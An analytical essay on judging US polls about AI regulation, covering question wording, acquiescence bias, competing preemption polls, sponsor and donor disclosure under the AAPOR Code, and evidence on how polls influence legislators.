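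### Agree or disagree

AIPI got its largest majorities on statements presented without an opposing argument. Besides the 86% who agreed with an "off switch", 84% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build systems smarter than humans until they can show they can control them. When AIPI asked about formal safety review of advanced models and gave both sides' arguments, 65% were in favour and 19% against.

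The subjects differ, so wording can't explain the whole gap. But some people agree with almost any statement, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%. Subtracting ten points from the off-switch result would still leave 76%. It is fair to conclude that few voters dislike the idea of an off switch, but not that 86% would back a bill requiring one after hearing what it would cost.

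The statement about losing control has a second fault. It combines two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should deal with it, so a voter who agrees with only one has no accurate answer.

Pollsters can reduce acquiescence by including statements on both sides of an issue. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a seven-point scale that averages responses to two statements in favour of slowing AI development and one against, with the score for the third reversed. Someone who strongly agrees with all three scores 5 instead of 7.

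Readers can also check a question's wording by comparing its results with those of a balanced question in the same survey. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,099 US adults in mid-2023 for *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. They found that 71% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", but only 49% said that AI was developing too fast when the other choices were "fine", "too slow" and "not sure".

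### Two opposite results on preemption

In November 2025, some members of Congress wanted to use the annual defence bill to stop states from regulating AI. Both sides had polls. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) asked 1,978 registered voters to choose between "a single national development policy" on AI and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". Respondents chose the national policy by 71% to 29%. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* found that 57% opposed preemption through the defence bill, 19% supported it and 24% were unsure.

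TechNet's question didn't mention blocking any state law or describe the national policy, which could be strict or require almost nothing. It also had no "don't know" option, although up to a quarter of respondents chose one elsewhere in the survey.

TechNet asked the question again near the end, "after learning more", and respondents favored the national policy by 75% to 25%. Between the two versions, each respondent had answered twelve other items. Most were arguments against state laws, such as that fragmented rules would weaken America's response to security threats, and only one was an argument for letting states lead. The result shifted by only four points, perhaps because the persuasion had started before the first version, when respondents considered whether China could be winning the AI race and whether a single national standard would keep the US competitive.

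TechNet also changes the wording of one of its questions in its summary. In the poll, 68% of respondents agreed that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to find security vulnerabilities and "should not set national security standards" for AI. TechNet drops "national" in the summary and says in the heading that most Americans don't want state and local authorities to set security standards. Many people could oppose giving a city council a role in national security and still want their state to make AI companies protect personal data.

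The Institute for Family Studies asked about Congress "adding a provision to a military spending bill" that "would block states from ...". This is closer to the actual proposal, but "block" is a harsh word, and the phrasing doesn't mention any national standard that might replace state laws. Some people may also have objected to using a military bill, but that probably mattered little, since the institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) found almost the same split, 55% to 18%, in June on a question about a ten-year block that didn't mention the military. The June article prints the whole question, the answer scale, the date and the sample size (763 voters). The November article, which reports the military-bill question, quotes only part of it, and its text gives no sample size or fieldwork dates.

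A three-way question in AIPI's June 2026 poll helps to reconcile the results:

- 50% thought states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation.
- 20% thought states should be allowed to set their own AI regulations.
- 16% thought states should not be allowed to regulate AI.
- 14% were not sure.

The first group could choose a national policy over 50 state ones and also oppose blocking the states before a national policy exists. Adding them to the 16% gives 66% who could side with TechNet, and adding them to the 20% gives 70% who could side with the Institute for Family Studies. The 2024 California polls show a similar pattern. The Chamber found that voters thought AI policy was better addressed at the federal level than at the state level, by 51% to 25%. AIPI and Ball found that 47% wanted California to lead if Congress stayed inactive, while 34% wanted only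 federal rules.

The Institute has since tried to write a neutral survey. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 62% of voters thought state governments should be free to regulate AI use in businesses and at home. They report that some respondents accused the survey of favouring AI companies, and offer this as evidence that it wasn't biased against them. The accusations mostly show that those respondents disliked AI. Having someone who favours preemption check the wording, as Ball did for AIPI, would be more convincing.

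### A dispute over loaded questions

Accusations of bias need checking as well. In *Polling as Propaganda* (March 2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, called a slide deck by Blue Rose Research "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". Blue Rose Research is the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor. The deck, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, supports some of ITIF's charges and contradicts others.

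ITIF objected to a question that forced a choice between helping workers and giving incentives to tech companies. Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%. The choice is lopsided, because the downside of one option is lower profits for tech companies and the downside of the other is lost American jobs. But when ITIF quoted the question, it left out the best argument for the incentives, that they would help America outcompete the rest of the world in AI.

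ITIF also wrote that Blue Rose presented a "rigged" economy as an established fact and then treated 64% agreement as confirmation. But respondents chose between two statements, and 26% picked the one saying things are mostly fair for everyone. Blue Rose asked this question in December 2025, in a different survey from the March question about workers and tech companies, so it couldn't have primed the March answers. The language about stacking the deck comes from Blue Rose's summary.

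A third complaint was that Blue Rose buried a balanced result (44% optimistic about AI's future development, 41% pessimistic) and led with the 69% who expected AI smarter than humans to be mostly harmful. The opening summary mentions neither number, and both are on the same slide. ITIF missed that the figures there for a similar question, about AI's long-term impact on society, leave 14% unaccounted for (18% were optimistic, 39% pessimistic and 29% unsure).

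ITIF's strongest criticism is of the advertising script at the end of the deck, which claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. Blue Rose gives no source for the claim. The slide reports how much videos increase support for Democrats, so it is openly a message test, and AAPOR's question about false or misleading statements applies to it just as it does to the Chamber's wording about startups. Blue Rose doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

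News coverage can add its own slant. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other.

### How far wording alone moves answers

Researchers have tested several wordings of a question about the six-month pause in some AI development that an open letter proposed in March 2023. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% supported a pause. Anthis and colleagues repeated this wording and got 69.1%. When they framed the question from the critics' side instead, support was 65.9%, a drop about as large as their margin of error.

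Rethink Priorities reports that YouGov later tried three framings and found between 58% and 61% in support, with 60% for the version that included a statement of opposition. Rethink Priorities then ran its own survey, which weakened the endorsement by saying only that "some" technology leaders had signed and added that others disagreed. It estimated support at 51%. Its sample and methods differed from YouGov's, so wording may not explain the whole drop. All three of YouGov's later results were also at least eight points below its first, a bigger gap than any between the framings.

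TechNet's poll also includes a small wording experiment. One part of the sample saw a statement that "individual states" should not control AI development for the rest of the country, and the other part saw a version about "large states like California or Texas". Agreement was 64% for the first version and 60% for the second, and disagreement was 17% and 23% respectively.

Describing AI in human terms seems to matter even less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people read seven or eight pages about AI. Some read text that gave AI human traits (models that "think" and "make decisions"), while others read plainer descriptions. Among the 815 people in the analysis, the wording made no substantial difference to views on topics such as loss of control and safety testing. The 97 who instead read openly alarming articles did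 change their views.

Information about AI's effects can also change policy preferences. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that a positive account of AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation.

These experiments suggest that readers should worry more about the facts, arguments and options in a question than about its adjectives. Within a single survey, changing the framing moved support for a pause by a few points. Support differed by 31 points between the two SB 1047 polls, which gave voters different facts, and the Chamber's poll presented only one side.

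### How to read a questionnaire

1. Put the headline next to the exact question and compare them word by word. Look for conditions or qualifiers that the summary has dropped.
2. Check the question's factual claims against the bill, especially whom it covers and what triggers a penalty.
3. Find the option that lost, and ask whether anyone is proposing it.
4. See whether people could choose a middle position or "not sure". The February 2026 questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2026) is a good model. It asks whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, offers "not sure", and reverses the order of the first two answers for some respondents.
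5. Read the earlier questions as an argument, and note which side they favour. Pew's questionnaire marks where it randomised the order, for example between confidence in the government to regulate AI and confidence in companies to use it responsibly.
6. Look for a poll on the same issue from the other side. If the majority survives both wordings, it is probably real. If it doesn't, look for a position, such as state rules until Congress acts, that would let the same voter give both answers.

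## Naming the funders, and what disclosure does for credibility with policymakers

Readers need to know which side paid for a poll before they can look for one from the other side. The AAPOR Code requires pollsters to name a poll's original funder as well as its sponsor. This rule is easy to apply when a donor pays for a particular poll, but much harder when a group pays for its polls out of general donations.

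The Code doesn't specify who counts as the original funder when a group pays for a poll with donations given for no particular purpose. On a narrow reading, the money belongs to the group, so the group has nobody else to name. On a broad reading, the donors are the original source and the group should name them. The narrow reading is more practical, because a group with thousands of small donors can hardly list them under every poll. But it also lets a group with one very large donor leave that name out of its polls, as long as the donor doesn't earmark the gift. A sensible compromise would be to name anyone who gave money for the poll itself and anyone who supplies a large share of the group's budget.

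Researchers must tell readers who paid for a survey, but they can decline to tell respondents if knowing might bias their answers. The Code forbids false claims to respondents about who is paying.

### Who paid for the polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) doesn't disclose its funding sources in the files for its June 2026 poll. On Manifund, a website where charities raise funds, it reported receiving about $2.3 million over twelve months from unnamed individual donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It listed two grants from the Fund totaling $1.635 million, about 71% of the money it received. AIPI's 2026 budget was $3.87 million, with about a quarter for polling, research and events.

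If no donor earmarked money for the poll, AIPI has complied with a narrow reading of the rule. But one funder supplied most of its income, and AIPI could have disclosed that in one sentence of the poll report.

The California Chamber of Commerce did worse, because its poll fell short of the basic rule. Rosenblatt addressed his August 2024 memo on SB 1047 to "Interested Parties" and named his firm, Bold Decision, but no sponsor. Someone who found the memo on the Chamber's website could guess the sponsor, but a legislative aide who received it as an attachment would have seen a poll by an unfamiliar firm, with no sign that a business lobby was behind it.

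TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) is clearer. It states that TechNet sponsored the poll and that the polling firm Morning Consult conducted it on 3 and 4 June 2025. It doesn't list TechNet's member companies, but readers who know TechNet is a technology trade group can tell roughly whose interests it represents.

The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) describes its November poll as conducted by YouGov "in partnership with" the institute, so it is unclear who paid. It also offers the methodology "upon request", although the Code requires most of that information at release.

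### What the sponsors want

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has been open about its aims. In its September 2024 release on SB 1047, it wrote that the AI field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role. It also wanted to "pressure lawmakers to take action" and to use polling to establish itself with them as an expert. The same passage had appeared in its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. On its current website, AIPI describes itself more mildly as an "independent research organization" and mentions that its founder, Daniel Colson, separately runs a lobbying group, the AI Policy Network.

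The AAPOR Code forbids political campaigning "under the guise of conducting research". A group that wants to shape opinion can still measure it honestly and then publicise the results to win votes, but it would break the rule if it used the questions to persuade the people answering them.

Other sponsors have equally clear aims. TechNet headed its June 2025 findings with the statement that most Americans want national standards, "not a patchwork of state AI laws". The Institute for Family Studies ended its release by urging policymakers to stop pursuing "measures voters have repeatedly rejected".

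A sponsor that wants a certain answer can choose the questions, the timing and the results it publishes, so readers should check those most closely. But a result isn't necessarily wrong because the sponsor wanted it. AIPI wanted to find support for SB 1047, and it found support again when a sceptic of AI regulation helped to write the question.

Some of these opportunities for bias matter more than others. If a sponsor ran the same poll on four random samples of 1,000 people and published only the most favourable result, it would overstate support for its side by about 1.6 points on average. That is much smaller than the gap between AIPI's July poll on SB 1047 and the Chamber's, so a reader with limited time would do better to examine the question wording.

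### Should donors be public?

*AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, criticised Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and doesn't have to disclose its donors. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaign ads but must disclose their funders. Routing the money through a nonprofit gets around that requirement. Public First Action's only publicly known donor, the AI company Anthropic, had given $20 million on the condition that none of it went towards influencing federal elections.

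The rival super PAC Leading the Future names all its donors, who include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. But it also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not disclose its other donors.

Transformer made an exception for issue work such as polling, which it said "arguably does not have a vital need for funding transparency". There is a good case for this, because readers can check a poll's questions and sample without knowing the donors, and donors to unpopular causes may face retaliation. That risk is why the US Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that Alabama couldn't force the NAACP, a civil rights group, to hand over its membership list.

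On the other hand, nobody outside the sponsor knows which questions it cut or which polls it never released, and knowing the donors' interests helps readers guess. Labels such as "pro-safety" and "pro-innovation" are a poor guide to those interests, since AI companies or their leaders help fund both networks.

When a group has a well-known position, as TechNet and AIPI do, readers probably learn most of what they need from the sponsor's name. Donors' names add much more when the sponsor has a bland name and no track record. Transformer's exception for polling is hard to defend when a group polls on a race that its own super PACs are trying to win.

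### Three polls of one primary

Public First Action did this in early 2026 in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, the state assembly member behind New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running in the Democratic primary there. According to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, supporters of stronger AI safeguards had spent about $600,000 to help him by March, and Leading the Future's network had spent $1.95 million on ads attacking him. Each side gave Transformer a poll. City & State's *Heard Around Town* (2026) reported that the campaign of another candidate, the lawyer George Conway, commissioned a third.

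| Who released the poll | Dates (2026) | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 26–27 February | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Leading the Future | 22–24 February | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Conway's campaign | 25 February – 2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |

Bores and Conway each did best in the poll that their own side released.

Public First Action's poll seems to be available in full, but without the group's name on it. Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026) has the same figures for all four candidates, along with the questions and crosstabs for 608 likely voters, but names no sponsor. Our Town's *Race for Congress* (2026) credited a poll with the same figures for Bores and Lasher to Dream NYC, a political committee. Briefly's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress* dates Dream NYC's poll to the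 same two days and notes that the committee backs Bores. These are almost certainly one poll with two possible sponsors, and no document establishes who paid for it.

West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* (2026) reports that Schoen Cooperman conducted Leading the Future's poll and that several of the candidates in it had already withdrawn. The full poll does not appear to be public.

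The crosstabs suggest that part of the gap has an innocent explanation. Public Policy Polling reached about a third of its voters by landline, where Bores had 7%, and the rest by text message, where he had 26%. Conway's pollster, GQR (2026), called landlines and mobile phones and put Bores at 11%. The nine-point difference between those two polls is about twice what chance would easily explain. Much of it might come from using text messages instead of calls, though a reader who knew only the sponsors would probably have blamed bias.

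Brad Carson, co-founder of Public First, told Transformer that the attack ads had resulted in Bores "leading the primary". Bores led the poll by one point, with a margin of error of about five points, so it couldn't show who was ahead or what effect the ads had. The AAPOR Code probably didn't require the pollster to correct Carson, because under the Code differences of interpretation aren't necessarily factual distortions.

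Lasher won the primary on 23 June, leading Bores by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Public First Action's poll had the eventual top two in front, while Leading the Future's had the winner in fourth place. This is only weak evidence that the first poll was better, because about 30% of voters were undecided in February and had almost four months to decide. Even in mid-May, Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* (2026) had Lasher at 22% and Bores at 20%, in the right order but far below their final shares.

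Readers can check a candidate poll against the election result, at least roughly, but they can rarely check an issue poll this way, so they depend more on disclosure. Americans won't vote on whether Congress should block state AI laws, and if one state put the question on its ballot, the result would reflect only that state's voters after a campaign.

### Does disclosure make people trust a poll?

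Pollsters would benefit from more public trust. In Verasight's *Fewer than a third of Americans trust public polling* (2026), 29% of US adults said they trusted public polling and 33% said they distrusted it, even though the respondents had volunteered for a survey panel.

Experiments on the public suggest that disclosure helps less than pollsters might hope. In *Trust in Survey Results*, Stefkovics and Kmetty (2025) asked people in the United States and Hungary to rate the trustworthiness of invented surveys from 1 to 7. The survey descriptions varied in sponsor, result, sample size, and whether they mentioned random selection or called the sample "representative". People's own characteristics, such as education and trust in science, explained more of the variation in ratings than the details about survey quality did. Larger samples raised trust, even though size doesn't remove the bias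 of an opt-in sample.

Disclosure can also lower trust. Holbrook, Lavrakas and colleagues (2025), in *Using Experimental Vignettes in Telephone Surveys*, describe a 1998 study by Presser and colleagues in which naming a sponsor with a stake in the issue reduced a poll's credibility in four of six cases. They also describe a 2024 study by Johnson and colleagues in which US adults trusted a survey less after learning several details of its methods, possibly because the details drew attention to its limitations. If so, a sponsor that discloses everything may be trusted less than a more secretive rival. Trusting a poll less can still be the right response if its sample is weak.

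Holbrook and colleagues also reported three of their own experiments, from telephone surveys conducted about two decades earlier. Interviewers read people in Ohio a description of a hypothetical poll, randomly varying its findings and methods, and asked whether the poll was accurate and whether policymakers should consider it. People rated more rigorous polls higher mainly when they were both able and motivated to think about the methods.

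People also judge polls more favorably when they agree with the results. Madson and Hillygus (2020), in *All the Best Polls Agree with Me*, found this in two experiments, one on candidates in the 2016 presidential election and one on a policy issue. In another experiment before that election, Kuru, Pasek and Traugott (2020), in *When Polls Disagree*, found that people thought a poll more credible if their preferred candidate was ahead. Traugott said in the Center for Political Studies' *Voters agree with polls that favor their candidates* that people judge polls by "whether the results confirm preexisting attitudes and beliefs". But the bias in the experiment shrank when people saw polls that differed in quality, so showing a good poll beside a poor one may reduce it more than adding a methods statement to either.

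All these experiments tested ordinary adults. Legislators' staff read polls as part of their job, so they should be more like the able and motivated people in Ohio who paid attention to methods. But they also have stronger political reasons to prefer convenient results, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

The former polling site FiveThirtyEight gave pollsters credit in its ratings for joining AAPOR's Transparency Initiative or sharing data with the Roper Center's archive, because such pollsters had tended to be more accurate in elections. But that may be because careful firms are more willing to join, and a good record with candidates doesn't show that a firm writes fair questions about AI.

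### What legislators do with polls

Field experiments have tested how polling affects legislators, though not on AI. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted.

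Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter had less success in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021). They invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did, and those who looked were no better afterwards at estimating what their constituents thought.

The New Mexico legislators received figures for their own districts on an upcoming vote, from academics with no stake in the outcome. Most AI polls are national and come from groups with a stake in the policy. A member of Congress who hears that a majority of likely voters want an "off switch" for powerful AI learns little about voters in one district, and has good reason to ask who wrote the question.

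The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) says on its Manifund page that it has delivered its polling data to senior policymakers in both parties and that the data was "well received". It also reports that more than 30 members of Congress have publicly engaged with topics such as superintelligence and loss of control, and claims substantial credit for much of that shift. But the page is an appeal to donors, and members of Congress had plenty of other reasons to start talking about AI. Even if AIPI deserves the credit, nobody can tell how much of it is due to the polls, because AIPI also briefs lawmakers, talks to the press and sends its president to testify.

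It is also hard to tell from the fate of SB 1047 how much polls influenced policymakers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, two weeks after AIPI's joint poll with Dean Ball again found a majority in favour. Majority support in most published polls wasn't enough to prevent the veto. But Newsom's stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models instead of the riskiest uses, and evidence of general support doesn't rebut that objection. The legislature had passed the bill in August, just after the Chamber publicised its poll showing more opposition than support, so both decisions went against the poll that came shortly before them.

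On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote fits a June poll by the Institute for Family Studies that had found strong opposition to such a moratorium. But TechNet's poll that month found 71% in favour of a single national policy, and senators could have cited that instead. State attorneys general and Republican governors had also lobbied against the moratorium, and a compromise between two Republican senators had just collapsed. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it, so not all 99 senators objected to the idea. By November, according to the Institute for Family Studies, the House majority leader was interested in putting preemption into the defence bill.

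None of these cases includes a comparison with what legislators would have done without the poll. AIPI or TechNet could provide one by copying the New Mexico experiment. Either group would estimate opinion on a pending AI bill in every district, send the figures to a random half of the offices, and publish how both halves voted.
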